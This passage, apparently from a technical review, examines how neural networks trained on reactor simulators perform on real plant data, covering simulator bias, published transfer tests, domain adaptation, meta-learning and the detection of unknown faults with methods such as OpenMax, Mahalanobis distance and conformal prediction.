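Here is an example with invented figures. A network has to tell fault A from fault B using one reading. In the simulator, the reading averages 0 units for fault A and 4 units for fault B, with random noise of 1 unit (one standard deviation). If the faults are equally common, the best boundary is midway, at 2 units. Now suppose that in the plant, the average for fault A is *b* units closer to fault B than the simulator predicts. The share of fault A cases that the network misdiagnoses is

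error = 1 − Φ(2 − b)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

| Simulator bias *b* | Fault A cases diagnosed as fault B |
|---|---|
| 0 units | 2.3% |
| 1 unit | 16% |
| 2 units | 50% |

A bias as large as the noise makes errors on plant data seven times as common. On simulated test runs, the network would be wrong 2.3% of the time regardless of the bias.

Wrong diagnoses can also look very certain. For these two simulated distributions, a reading of 3 units gives fault B a probability of 98%. With a bias of 2 units, about one in six real cases of fault A would produce a reading at least that high.

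Longer recordings reduce noise but not bias. If the network averages 16 independent readings, the noise falls to 0.25 units, and the error rate with a bias of 1 unit falls to almost zero. With a bias of 2 units, the error rate stays at 50%, and with 2.5 units it rises to 98%.

How much the gap between simulator and plant harms diagnosis depends on the ratio of that gap to half the distance between the faults. A pressure error of 1 bar hardly matters if two faults differ by 20 bar, but it makes them indistinguishable if they differ by 2 bar. Researchers can estimate this ratio by simulating an event the plant has recorded, subtracting the simulated curve from the measured one, and comparing the difference with the distance between similar faults in the training data.

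The measurement needs to be repeated as the plant changes. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025) describes work by Palmer and colleagues on synthetic data for a digital twin, a computer model that runs alongside a real machine. Their twin modeled AGN-201, a small reactor at Idaho State University. A growing error between actual and synthetic data can show when the synthetic data needs to be regenerated.

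### Tests with data from real reactors

A direct test would train a network on simulated faults and score it on recordings of real faults with confirmed causes. No such test of accident diagnosis at a power reactor seems to have been published. Several nuclear studies come close, but each lacks one necessary part.

Yi and colleagues (2024) tested four neural detectors and PCA on six accidents simulated with PCTRAN, then on the real main-pump trip, which began at 85% power. The figures below are averages across the simulated accidents.

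| Detector | F1 on simulated accidents | F1 on the real pump trip |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Trans (Yi and colleagues' network) | 0.989 | 0.980 |
| DAGMM | 0.972 | 0.914 |
| TranAD | 0.961 | 0.855 |
| LSTM-VAE | 0.960 | 0.915 |
| PCA | 0.912 | 0.921 |

The scores fell only slightly, and PCA moved from last place to second. Yi and colleagues retrained every detector on normal data from the real plant, so the result shows that the same designs can work on real data after retraining. It does not show whether a network trained only on simulations would work in a real plant. The detectors also did not have to name the fault.

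F1 also makes the two tests look more alike than they were. Half of the simulated test readings were abnormal, compared with about 5% of the real ones (859 of 18,000). The published precision and recall imply that TS-Trans raised about four false alarms in 17,141 normal plant readings (0.02%), but about 20 in 900 normal simulated readings (2%). Its lower F1 on the plant data came from missing about 30 abnormal readings. All 859 abnormal plant readings came from a single pump trip, so the test covers one real event.

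Researchers in CORTEX, a European project on reactor monitoring, applied simulation-trained networks to real plants. They studied neutron noise, the small fluctuations of the neutron flux around its average, which can reveal vibrating fuel or disturbances in the coolant. NTUA (2020), a report by the National Technical University of Athens, covers measurements from four power reactors: Gösgen in Switzerland, a German four-loop plant, and two Russian-designed VVER plants in Hungary and the Czech Republic.

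Papaoikonomou and colleagues trained their networks on simulated signals from 44 neutron detectors. On simulated test data for the beginning of the cycle, the best network identified the type of disturbance with 99.9% accuracy and located a vibrating fuel assembly with a root-mean-square error of 0.39 assembly widths. When they added white noise, with the simulated physics unchanged, accuracy fell to 88.6% and the location error rose to 3.24 widths. They then adapted a network to measurements from the real reactor, and it indicated a vibrating assembly at position J5. They could not check this result because nobody knew whether that assembly was actually vibrating.

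In *Machine learning for analysis of real nuclear plant data*, Kollias, Yu and colleagues (2022) faced the same problem at the German reactor. They supported their network's answer with a different method, which found a similar disturbance nearby. The two locations were two grid positions apart in each direction, in a core about 17 positions wide. This is fairly weak support, because the other method also compares the measurements with simulated disturbances, so an error in the simulations could cause the same mistake in both.

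Measured data also contain errors that a reactor simulator would never produce. At SAFARI-1, a 20 MW research reactor in South Africa, staff measure the neutron flux at the start of each cycle by inserting copper wires into the core by hand and later scanning their radioactivity at 180 points. A badly inserted wire gives a distorted profile even if the core is healthy. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles*, Kgolobe, Bokov and colleagues (2026) looked for such profiles in measurements from 92 cycles. They had no labelled anomalies, so they grouped the profiles by shape and trained autoencoders on the measurements. The autoencoders worked better for the centre of the core than for its edge. The study used no simulated training data, so it does not test transfer, but it shows that a real reactor's archive can contain many anomalies caused by measurement errors.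 A classifier trained on simulated faults could easily misclassify these as faults in the core.

Some work uses real turbine-side data. Stefenon and Yow describe a study by Zhang and colleagues, separate from the ACP100 drift tests, that applied a graph-based autoencoder to an actual plant's circulating water system, which supplies the condenser with cooling water. According to Stefenon and Yow's summary, the autoencoder gave earlier and more reliable diagnoses than traditional measures. The method learns mostly from unlabelled plant data, so it avoids the simulation gap but depends on what the plant has already recorded.

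### Tests on a second simulator, a test loop and robots

Researchers can imitate the move to a real plant by testing a network on a different simulator from the one used to train it. In *Robust AI for Accident Diagnosis of Nuclear Power Plants Using Meta-Learning*, Lee, Lee and Kim (2022) trained an ordinary deep network on a simulator of a 900 MW Westinghouse PWR, reaching 99.7% accuracy in training. When they tested it on PCTRAN simulations of the APR1400, a larger Korean design, it diagnosed only 7 of 40 cases correctly. All seven were LOCAs, and it misdiagnosed every tube rupture, steam line break and normal case.

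This is probably the clearest nuclear example of how badly a high simulator score can mislead. It doesn't measure the gap between a simulator and its own plant, which should be smaller because the two have the same design. The ten normal cases seem to come from a single recording, since the test data contain only one normal run.

Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real test loop filled with liquid sodium at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The loop has pumps, heaters and 143 instrument channels, but no reactor. Blakely added the same kinds of artificial disturbance to normal recordings from both and allowed each detector a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. These are the shares of disturbed readings that the best detector of each type flagged:

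| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real loop | Neural, simulator | Neural, real loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Small setpoint changes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Physically consistent shift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Growing sensor noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Replayed readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
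| Sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The best classical detectors, such as PCA, did almost as well on the real loop as in simulation, while the neural detectors nearly stopped working. Blakely trained each detector separately on normal data from the process it monitored, so this was not a transfer test either. The neural detectors' poor results must have a cause other than transfer, perhaps the greater variety of normal operation in the real record. Blakely also points out that the two processes differ, so the design cannot show how much of the drop comes from the difference between simulated and real data.

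The ranking of the 11 detectors carried over better than their scores, although about 22% of detector pairs swapped order between the two processes. A simulator comparison can therefore help researchers decide which designs to try first, but not estimate how many faults a design would detect in a plant. Blakely cites similar findings by Hartung and colleagues, who benchmarked 30 methods and found much lower scores on two real pilot plants than researchers usually report for the simulated chemical process.

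The most direct test comes from industrial robots. *FactoryNet* (Petersen, Jawahar and colleagues, 2026) trained fault detectors on simulated robot arms and tested them on two real ones. The detectors did no better than guessing in any configuration. A network trained to recognise the stage of a robot's task did transfer, reaching 76% and 67% of the accuracy of a network trained on real data on the two robots respectively. The simulator reproduced the normal sequence of movements well enough, but not the small changes that a fault causes.

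Petersen and colleagues calibrated the simulator for one fault, an extra load on a robot arm, by adjusting it until it reproduced how the load changes the arm's motor current. A detector trained only on the new simulations then achieved an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the real arm, compared with 0.61 before. When the detector used the arm's position error instead, calibration helped only after the simulator also imitated the timing of the real data recorder. The calibration used real recordings of that fault, and it did not carry over to the other robot.

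A reactor's physics differs from a robot arm's, so the near-chance result does not predict how a network would perform in a nuclear plant. Pipe breaks change many readings by large amounts, unlike an extra load on a gripper. The calibration result is more useful because it suggests checking the simulator's accuracy for each reading, starting with those that distinguish the faults. For a loss of condenser vacuum, for example, condenser pressure matters more than neutron flux.

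### Varying the simulator's noise and settings

Several remedies can make a network less sensitive to the gap, but they need different data from the plant:

| Remedy | Plant data needed |
|---|---|
| Noise variation | normal recordings, to measure each instrument's noise |
| Parameter variation | records that show realistic ranges for the settings |
| Fine-tuning | labelled recordings of several conditions, including faults |
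| Feature alignment | unlabelled recordings with a similar mix of conditions to the simulated data |
| Meta-learning | none in its simplest form, otherwise a few labelled examples of each fault |

Noise is the easiest variation to add. The researcher measures each instrument's noise during steady operation, then adds new random noise of that size to the simulated readings each time the network trains on them. According to Stefenon and Yow, Lin and colleagues used noisy copies of the training data to help networks that had generalised poorly from a single power level.

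For parameter variation, the researcher also draws the simulator's uncertain settings at random for each run but keeps the fault's label the same. Safety analysts draw settings this way to estimate a code's uncertainty. The settings can include valve closing times, controller gains, heat transfer coefficients and cooling-water temperature.

Another invented example shows why this helps. Two faults differ by 4 units in reading 1 and by 3 units in reading 2, and the noise in both readings has a standard deviation of 1 unit. The best linear classifier weights each reading by the difference between the faults divided by the variance, so the weights are 4 and 3. Suppose that varying the simulator's settings makes reading 1 vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 units, which raises its total variance from 1 to 5. Its weight falls from 4 to 0.8, while that of reading 2 stays at 3.

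| Situation | Errors when trained on fixed settings | Errors when trained on varied settings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator matches the plant | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Reading 1 has a bias of 2 units towards the other fault | 18% | 7% |

The network trained on varied settings does worse on the original simulator but much better in the biased plant, so choosing by simulator score would pick the wrong network. The benefit comes from reading 2. If reading 1 were the only input, varying its settings symmetrically would leave the boundary at the midpoint, and the only improvement would be less confident answers.

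Computing time limits this method. NPPAD took about eight weeks to generate, so ten variants of each run would take one computer about a year and a half. The ranges also have to include the real plant's behavior. No range of valve closing times would have reproduced the unexpected valve closure at Robinson, because the simulator's model left out the valve's electrical supply.

Some researchers build physical laws into the network instead. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviewed 212 studies of this approach, mostly on batteries and bearings. The studies consistently reported that it predicted better than conventional methods, but the review found too little evidence for some of the claims that physical knowledge overcomes the known weaknesses of purely data-driven models, such as poor generalisation.

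### Fine-tuning on plant data

Fine-tuning takes a network trained on simulations and trains it further on plant data. Researchers usually lower the learning rate so that the weights change only a little. They may also keep the early layers fixed, because these detect general patterns such as falling pressure, and retrain only the later layers, which turn those patterns into a diagnosis.

Fine-tuning on plant data requires labelled recordings of the conditions that the network should recognise. A plant might have a dozen recorded turbine trips and load rejections, but no tube rupture. Fine-tuning on these recordings could improve the diagnosis of turbine trips but worsen that of tube ruptures, because the training would not penalise mistakes on tube ruptures. Mixing simulated runs of every fault into the new training data reduces this risk. Afterwards, the researcher should retest the network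 on the simulator for all the faults, not just those with plant recordings.

Fine-tuning a classifier on normal data alone is worse, because the easiest way to reduce the training error is to classify everything as normal. Normal data are better suited to training a detector such as an autoencoder. A separate classifier trained on simulator data can then identify the fault.

Training a network on real data for normal operation and simulated data for faults can also fail, because the network may learn to treat a feature of simulated data, such as its lack of noise, as the sign of a fault. It would then classify every real fault as normal, because readings from a real plant lack that feature. The researcher can guard against this by including simulated normal runs in the training data and checking that the network also classifies new simulated normal runs as normal.

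### Aligning simulated and plant data

Feature alignment tries to make the network represent simulated and real recordings in the same way. The network's last hidden layer turns each recording into a list of numbers, called features, and the output layer uses them to calculate the diagnosis. If plant recordings have different features from simulated recordings of the same condition, the output layer may give the wrong diagnosis. Alignment adds a penalty for this difference during training.

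A common penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For simulated features s and plant features p,

MMD² = average k(s, s′) + average k(p, p′) − 2 · average k(s, p)

The function k measures how similar two sets of features are. One example is k(a, b) = exp(−|a − b|² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 for very different ones. A larger width σ makes the similarity fall more slowly as the features differ more. The three averages cover pairs of simulated recordings, pairs of plant recordings and mixed pairs. If the two groups have the same distribution, a mixed pair is on average as similar as any other, and the MMD is zero.

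Training then has three steps. The network processes a batch of labelled simulated runs and a batch of unlabelled plant recordings. The program calculates the diagnosis error on the simulated runs alone and the MMD between the two batches. Finally, it adjusts the weights to reduce

L = L_diagnosis + λ · MMD²

where λ sets how much the alignment counts.

Adversarial training replaces the MMD with a second network, called a discriminator, that learns to tell from the features whether a recording came from the simulator or the plant. The main network learns both to diagnose the simulated faults and to produce features that keep the discriminator from identifying the source. Adversarial training can find differences that a fixed formula misses, but it is harder to keep stable because the two networks are trained toward opposing objectives.

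The CORTEX researchers used self-supervised alignment, which gives the network an extra task that needs no fault labels. Papaoikonomou and colleagues removed part of each simulated or real signal and trained the network to predict it, giving the prediction error and the diagnosis error equal weight. Kollias and colleagues used other tasks, such as recognising how they had rotated a recording's map of the core. They also tracked a simple form of MMD, the distance between the average simulated features and the average plant features. This distance shrank during training, but that does not show that the diagnoses became correct.

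Alignment is most likely to go wrong when the plant data are all normal. Suppose the simulated data contain equal numbers of normal runs, fault A and fault B, with average feature values of 0, 6 and 10. The plant recordings are all normal, but a small difference between simulator and plant puts their average at 1. The simulated average is 5.3, so the easiest way to match the averages is to shift the plant data from 1 to 5.3. This puts healthy operation next to fault A, and the network would constantly report a fault.

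Aligning plant data only with simulated normal runs avoids this mistake. In the example, it would correctly shift the plant data from 1 to 0. The same shift suits fault A only if the simulator has the same error during that fault. If the error there is 2 units, the shift removes only half of it. Normal recordings cannot be used to determine this error, because they contain no information about how the plant behaves during the fault.

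In *Digital Twin-Driven Adaptive Sim-to-Real Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues study how the gap between simulated and real bearing vibrations depends on the fault. They argue that using the same alignment for all faults can make simulated data for one fault resemble another. Their method rewards corrections that reduce the MMD while keeping the fault types distinguishable. They then train on real data for the healthy state and, for each fault, on a few real examples plus corrected simulations. A factory can get those real fault examples from worn-out bearings, but a nuclear plant cannot supply them for most accidents.

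The robot experiments also give reason for caution, because aligning the features did not make the uncalibrated simulator's faults detectable. If a simulated fault has the wrong effect, or no effect, on the relevant reading, matching the distributions will not correct it.

Many nuclear studies of "transfer" train a network at one simulated power level and adapt it to another, which is easier than moving from a simulator to a real plant. Stefenon and Yow describe one method of this general kind by Li and colleagues, who added an MMD penalty to a convolutional network to adapt it to different operating conditions. This is useful because plants change power, but if the same simulator produces both datasets, they share its simplified physics and clean signals, and both include every kind of fault. Successful transfer between 100% and 75% power is therefore little evidence that a network will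 work in a plant.

### Meta-learning

Meta-learning trains a network to learn a new task from a few examples. Lee and colleagues used a version called a prototypical network, which diagnoses a recording by comparing it with a typical example of each fault.

They first turned the readings into pictures. Each picture covers 120 seconds and contains coloured graphs of 15 readings, chosen from the emergency procedures of Korean plants. The colours show how far each reading is above or below its steady value. A convolutional network converts each picture into a list of numbers. During training, it learns to give pictures of the same accident similar lists and pictures of different accidents dissimilar ones. The average of the lists for each accident is its prototype.

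To diagnose a new recording, the program calculates the squared distance to each prototype and picks the nearest. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the distance is 0.09 to the LOCA prototype and 1.50 to the tube-rupture prototype, so the program diagnoses a LOCA.

The prototypical network correctly diagnosed 36 of the 40 cases from the second simulator, compared with 7 for the ordinary network. All four cases it misdiagnosed were steam line breaks. Its training accuracy was lower, at 96.0% compared with 99.7%, which makes this another case where the network that scored higher on its training simulator did worse on other data.

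Part of the improvement may come from the pictures rather than the network. Measuring each reading from its own steady value removes any constant difference between the simulators, and a simpler network could use the same adjustment. Lee and colleagues do not specify whether the ordinary network also received the pictures, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of the pictures from that of the network. Testing both networks on both kinds of input would separate these effects.

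The approach assumes that the simulator and the plant show the same trends, even if their values differ. This assumption is reasonable for the fall in pressuriser pressure during a LOCA. It fails where the simulator gets the direction of a trend wrong, as with the steam generator level in NPPAD's load rejections. If a plant has a few recordings of a fault, researchers can recalculate that fault's prototype from them without retraining the network. For faults the plant has never recorded, they must rely on the simulated prototype.

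### A test sequence for the real plant

Researchers can test a finished network on stored plant data in three stages, starting with the data that are easiest to get. They should freeze the network's weights and alarm thresholds beforehand and use recordings made after any that were used for training.

Testing starts with recordings of normal operation, where every fault diagnosis is a false alarm. The recordings should cover summer and winter, and the beginning and end of a fuel cycle. The false-alarm rate per decision has to be very low because the network makes so many decisions. At Blakely's limit of 0.1%, a detector that decides every 30 seconds raises about three false alarms a day, and one that decides every second raises about 86. A short test cannot show that false alarms are rare enough. Even if a 30-day test has none, the true rate could be as high as one every ten days, at 95%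 confidence, assuming false alarms occur independently.

Planned manoeuvres come next, such as power reductions, pump changeovers, turbine valve tests and taking a feedwater heater out of service. Many readings change, but the staff know what caused the change and when it began. A network that reports a load rejection during a planned power reduction was probably trained on too few ordinary load changes. Researchers can also simulate the same manoeuvre and compare the curves to measure directly the gap between simulator and plant for each reading. If the simulated steam generator level responds too fast during the manoeuvre, it probably does in the fault runs too.

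The last stage uses recorded trips and other real disturbances whose causes the plant's investigators have confirmed. The researcher replays each one at its original speed, starting with several hours of normal operation so that the start of the recording doesn't reveal when the fault begins. The main results are the first diagnosis, the time until the diagnosis is correct and stays correct, and any change in the diagnosis after the reactor trips. The period before the trip needs its own score, because the shutdown changes many readings in the same way whatever the original fault was.

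Most plants have few such events, so the results will be uncertain. If the network diagnoses five out of five trips correctly, its true success rate could be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. With 20 out of 20, the lower limit rises to 86%. Trips that researchers used to calibrate the simulator or fine-tune the network do not count towards these totals. If the network fails and researchers use the failed cases to correct it, they need new recordings to test it again.

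Most plants will have no recordings of tube ruptures or large pipe breaks. The best available substitute is data from a second simulator with different equations, preferably a system code that engineers have validated against experiments and set up for the same plant. If the network fails on that data, that would be a good reason not to start shadow operation, in which the network runs on live data without influencing the plant or its operators.

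## Faults the simulator never produced

Even if a simulator matched its plant exactly, the network would be unprepared for unknown faults, which are kinds of fault absent from its training data. No list of faults is complete. *Neural Network Recognition of Nuclear Power Plant Transients* (Bartlett, Danofsky and colleagues, 1993) describes the first year of work on the diagnostic adviser for the Duane Arnold plant. After discussions with the plant's staff, the team chose 85 scenarios as a starting point and simulated just over half of them that year.

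### Why the probabilities always favour a known name

An ordinary classifier has to give an unknown fault one of its known names, because its output probabilities always add up to 1. Take a network with three possible answers: LOCA, tube rupture and normal operation. Its training data contain no steam line breaks. With invented scores, its output might look like this:

| | LOCA | Tube rupture | Normal operation |
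|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for a real LOCA | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Probabilities | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 |
| Scores for a steam line break | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Probabilities | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 |

All three scores are lower for the steam line break, which suggests that none of the answers fits well. The probabilities don't show this, because they depend only on the differences between the scores. A rule that accepted only diagnoses with a probability above 90% would accept the diagnosis in both cases. Kim, Chae and Koo (2024), in *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*, warn that networks often classify unfamiliar inputs with a probability near 100%.

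### Combined faults

Two known faults occurring together cause a similar problem. Suppose a network gives a LOCA and a steam line break a score of 5 each, and a tube rupture a score of −4. The probabilities are 0.50, 0.50 and almost zero. An operator would probably take this to mean that only one of the two breaks has occurred, when both have.

Giving each fault its own independent probability avoids the competition:

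p_k = 1 / [1 + exp(−z_k)]

The loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA) and the steam line break now each get a probability of 0.993, and the tube rupture gets 0.018. If every probability is low, the program can output "unknown".

In *Pattern Recognition Techniques for Transient Detection to Enhance Nuclear Reactors' Operational Safety*, Attieh, Gribok and colleagues trained a separate network for each of eight accidents, using 48 runs from the simulator of the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. They also trained each network to reject the other seven. They planned to accept a diagnosis only if a network's output was very close to the expected value, and to label everything else "don't know".

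Even with a separate output for each fault, a network still relies on the combined readings resembling each fault's usual pattern. A large break can hide a small one, and two breaks together can empty the reactor circuit faster than either would alone. Attieh and colleagues describe an earlier system by Cheon and Chang that used alarms and equipment status as well as plant readings. It identified several simultaneous transients but performed worse on transients absent from its training.

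NPPAD contains no combined faults, so it cannot be used to test how a network handles them. A basic test would need only one run for each pair of faults, which would take about 150 hours of computing in total.

### The Duane Arnold adviser

The adviser was trained on data from the training simulator for Duane Arnold, a boiling water reactor. An early version used 97 plant variables to distinguish 23 transients. One network detected that something was wrong within 52 seconds in all 41 simulated scenarios. Five more networks each supplied one digit of a binary code identifying the fault, and the slowest full diagnosis took 211 seconds. Five binary digits allow 32 codes, and 23 of these were assigned to known transients, so an unknown fault that produced random digits would have been identified as a known transient 72% of the time.

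The researchers therefore estimated how wrong each diagnosis might be. *Error prediction for a nuclear power plant fault-diagnostic advisor using neural networks* describes an early version for ten transients, based on stacked generalisation. In this method, researchers train the adviser repeatedly, leaving out a different part of the data each time, and record its errors on the part left out. A second network then learns to predict those errors. *Nuclear power plant fault-diagnosis using neural networks with error estimation* reports error bounds for diagnoses of 22 transients from the Duane Arnold simulator. In a 1996 follow-up, *Nuclear power plant fault diagnosis using neural networks with error estimation by series association*, the second network received both the plant readings and the adviser's diagnosis. This gave more accurate error estimates with less computing in tests on 33 scenarios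 covering 25 transients.

A large predicted error warns operators not to rely on the diagnosis. It can also show that the adviser needs more training data, according to Kim (1994) in *Reliability assessment of nuclear power plant fault-diagnostic systems using artificial neural networks*. But the second network learned only from errors on known transients, and the 1996 tests varied the severity and noise rather than the kind of fault. Those tests are evidence that the method works for weak or noisy versions of known faults. For a new kind of fault, the error estimate could be as unreliable as the diagnosis.

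### "Don't know" answers and the Paks simulator

Bartal, Lin and Uhrig (1995) argued that a classifier needs a measure of how close new data are to its training data, which ordinary layered networks lack. They used a probabilistic neural network, which stores its training examples and compares each new recording with them. In its standard form, it calculates for each fault k

f_k(x) = average of exp(−|x − x_i|² / 2σ²)

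over that fault's stored examples x_i. The width σ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. An example at distance σ contributes 0.61, and one at 5σ contributes about 0.000004. If f_k is tiny for every fault, the program can answer "don't know". Bartal and colleagues demonstrated the classifier on simulator data for San Onofre Unit 1 in California, and combined successive answers during a transient to make the diagnosis more accurate and consistent.

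Embrechts and Benedek (2004), in *Hybrid identification of nuclear power plant transients with artificial neural networks*, studied the same problem with the simulator of Hungary's Paks plant. They report that their hybrid method correctly classified both labelled malfunctions and unlabelled ones, the "don't-know" type. Probabilistic methods and layered networks trained by backpropagation were the most robust against mistaking an unlabelled malfunction for a known one. The layered networks' robustness is surprising given Bartal and colleagues' argument, but such a network can learn to reject some unfamiliar patterns if its training includes examples to reject, as in the Watts Bar study.

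The Paks work also showed that the simulator itself can affect the results. Embrechts and Benedek had to allow for drift in its electronics, the conversion of signals to digital values, and numerical errors that accumulated during a run. Any of these could make a known fault look unfamiliar.

### Distance from the training data

Most current methods calculate a novelty score and label a fault "unknown" when the score passes a threshold. They differ mainly in how they calculate the score. Most studies cover reactor accidents, but *An intelligent fault detection method for PWR-type nuclear power plants* (Arshad, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that separates known from unknown faults in feedwater heaters.

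One common score is the Mahalanobis distance from the nearest known fault:

D² = smallest value over k of (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

Here h contains the features the network calculates from the readings, μ_k is their average for fault k, and Σ is their covariance matrix. The chi-squared detector uses the same formula but measures distance from normal operation.

A single average describes a fault poorly if its small and large versions look different. Aseeri (2026), in *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems*, therefore compares each window of readings with individual training windows. The method, called SCOPE, first trains a convolutional network to give windows from the same accident similar features and windows from different accidents dissimilar ones. Its novelty score is

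S = (1 − e · e₅) / 2

where e is the new window's feature vector, scaled to length 1, and e₅ is the vector of the fifth most similar training window. The score is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles.

OpenMax, which Kim and colleagues used, adds an "unknown" answer to an already trained classifier:

1. For each known fault, average the scores of the correctly classified training examples.
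2. Fit a statistical distribution to the largest distances between those examples and their average.
3. For a new recording, use this distribution to calculate ω_k, the probability that an example of fault k would be closer to the average than the recording is.
4. Reduce each score to (1 − ω_k) · z_k, and give the sum of the removed amounts to "unknown".
5. Turn the new scores into probabilities as usual.

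In the three-class example, suppose a steam line break occurs and ω is 0.9 for all three answers. The probability of "unknown" is then 0.65, and the probability of a LOCA falls from 0.94 to 0.15. For a real LOCA, with ω = 0.05 for the LOCA and 0.9 for the other two answers, the probability of a LOCA is still 0.84.

Kim and colleagues tested this on simulated LOCAs, tube ruptures and steam line breaks in a three-loop PWR, leaving one accident out of the training data each time. They also tried three activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions between a network's layers. All nine networks classified the trained accidents perfectly before OpenMax was added. The shares of the omitted accident that they recognised as unknown were:

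| Omitted accident | ELU | tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCA | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tube rupture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Steam line break | 99.1% | 89.4% | 37.8% |

A perfect score on known accidents therefore does not show how well a network will reject unknown ones. The results are also somewhat optimistic, because Kim and colleagues report the OpenMax setting with the best average accuracy, and that average included the omitted accident. Nobody has the data to choose a setting this way for a truly unknown fault. Kim and colleagues suggest choosing it by treating known accidents as unknown, which is reasonable but assumes that the real unknown fault will be about as easy to recognise.

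### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder trained on known faults should reconstruct them well and others badly. Its novelty score is the average squared difference between the readings y and their reconstruction ŷ:

E = average of (y − ŷ)²

The engineer might set the threshold so that 1% of known fault recordings exceed it.

An autoencoder can miss an unknown fault if it happens to reconstruct the readings well. For example, one trained separately on falling pressure and rising steam flow may reproduce a new combination of the two with little error. A combined fault would then go unnoticed, although neither single fault explains all the readings.

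### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained from different random starting weights. Their outputs usually match on data similar to their training data and may differ on other data. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, so the program can draw many sets of weights and compare the resulting outputs. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this by leaving dropout on during diagnosis and running the same network repeatedly.

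The disagreement between the answers is

I = H(average p) − average H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p_k ln(p_k)

H measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Suppose one network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a LOCA and 0.1 to a tube rupture, while another assigns the reverse. The average is 0.5 for each fault, and I is 0.37. If both networks had assigned 0.5 to each fault, the average would be the same but I would be zero. A high I suggests unfamiliar data, while an even split with a low I suggests that the readings fit two known faults equally well.

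Agreement is weaker evidence. All the networks learn from the same simulator, so they can all give an unknown fault the same wrong name.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to set the threshold for any of these scores. It uses m runs of known faults that played no part in training, called calibration runs. The engineer chooses the largest acceptable share α of known faults that the program may reject as unknown, sorts the calibration runs by novelty score, and takes as threshold the score at position

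k = (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Aseeri had 142 calibration runs. For α = 5%, k is 143 × 0.95 = 135.85, rounded up to 136, so the threshold is the 136th-lowest score. A new run of a known fault then has at most a 5% chance of scoring above it.

This guarantee holds for any distribution, but it requires the calibration runs and the new run to be exchangeable. If they were shuffled, no one could tell from their scores which run was new. Readings within one run are strongly related, so Aseeri gives each run a single score, the highest of all its windows.

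The simulation gap breaks this assumption, because real accidents differ systematically from the simulated calibration runs. Aseeri lists sensor drift, recalibration, ageing and operator actions among the causes. SCOPE divides α by a safety margin that averages 1.52 to allow for small violations of the assumption. Aseeri acknowledges that this margin does not protect against arbitrary differences between simulator and plant, and recommends regular recalibration on recent, plant-representative runs of known accidents. Most plants do not have such runs.

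Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee does not cover detection of unknown faults. At a target of 1%, the safety margin pushed k above 142, so there was no finite threshold. SCOPE then met the target by rejecting no known accidents, but it also detected no unknown ones. The guarantee is also an average over known accidents, so a rare one could be rejected much more often than 5% of the time.

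### Withholding whole accident families from NPPAD

To test SCOPE, Aseeri trained it on four families of accident in NPPAD (LOCAs, tube ruptures, steam line breaks and feedwater line breaks) and treated all other conditions as unknown. Five of the unknown conditions had between 82 and 101 runs each, and the other six, including normal operation, had only one each. Aseeri did not split any run across the training, validation, calibration and test sets.

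The main result is the AUROC (another name for the AUC), which here measures how well the novelty score separates unknown runs from runs of known accidents. The averages over five trainings were:

| Novelty score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| SCOPE (distance to the fifth-nearest window) | 0.884 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.820 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.811 |
| Autoencoder | 0.803 |
| Highest output probability | 0.784 |
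| OpenMax | 0.758 |

SCOPE's lead is probably real but somewhat overstated. Aseeri compared four versions of SCOPE's score on the same unknown accidents used for the headline result, and chose the version that detected them best. SCOPE's AUROC also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.051.

With a target of rejecting 5% of known runs, SCOPE rejected 3.8% of them and detected about 81% of the unknown runs in the five larger groups. It detected nearly all rod withdrawals, rod insertions, load rejections and letdown line breaks, but only 8.8% of boron dilutions. (Aseeri's conclusion still lists letdown breaks as difficult, apparently because an earlier version of the score detected only 13% of them.) The standard deviation for boron dilutions was 19.7 percentage points, as would happen if four trainings detected none and the fifth detected 44%. Whether SCOPE detects this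 fault may therefore depend on the network's random starting weights.

Aseeri also left out each of the four main families in turn. SCOPE detected almost all the omitted LOCAs, tube ruptures and feedwater line breaks, but only 36% of steam line breaks. Kim and colleagues, using a different simulator and method, also found steam line breaks the hardest to reject. Aseeri's explanation is that steam line breaks resemble the remaining known accidents, especially tube ruptures.

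SCOPE needs 30 readings at ten-second intervals before it can produce its first output, at about 290 seconds. In the NRC's typical tube rupture, the reactor has already tripped by then.

### Why known accidents are a harder comparison than normal operation

The chi-squared detector, measured against normal operation, reached an AUC of 0.9989 on NPPAD, far above the 0.820 for Mahalanobis distance in Aseeri's test. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first is for single readings and the second for whole runs. But a large difference is expected, because normal operation in NPPAD covers only a narrow range of readings, and almost any accident soon pushes readings outside it.

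Known accidents cover a much wider range of readings. The four families include breaks ranging in size from very small to large, and the recordings follow the plant as pressures fall, pumps start and the reactor shuts down. An unknown accident can pass through states similar to those of a known one, partly because the same safety systems respond to both kinds of accident.

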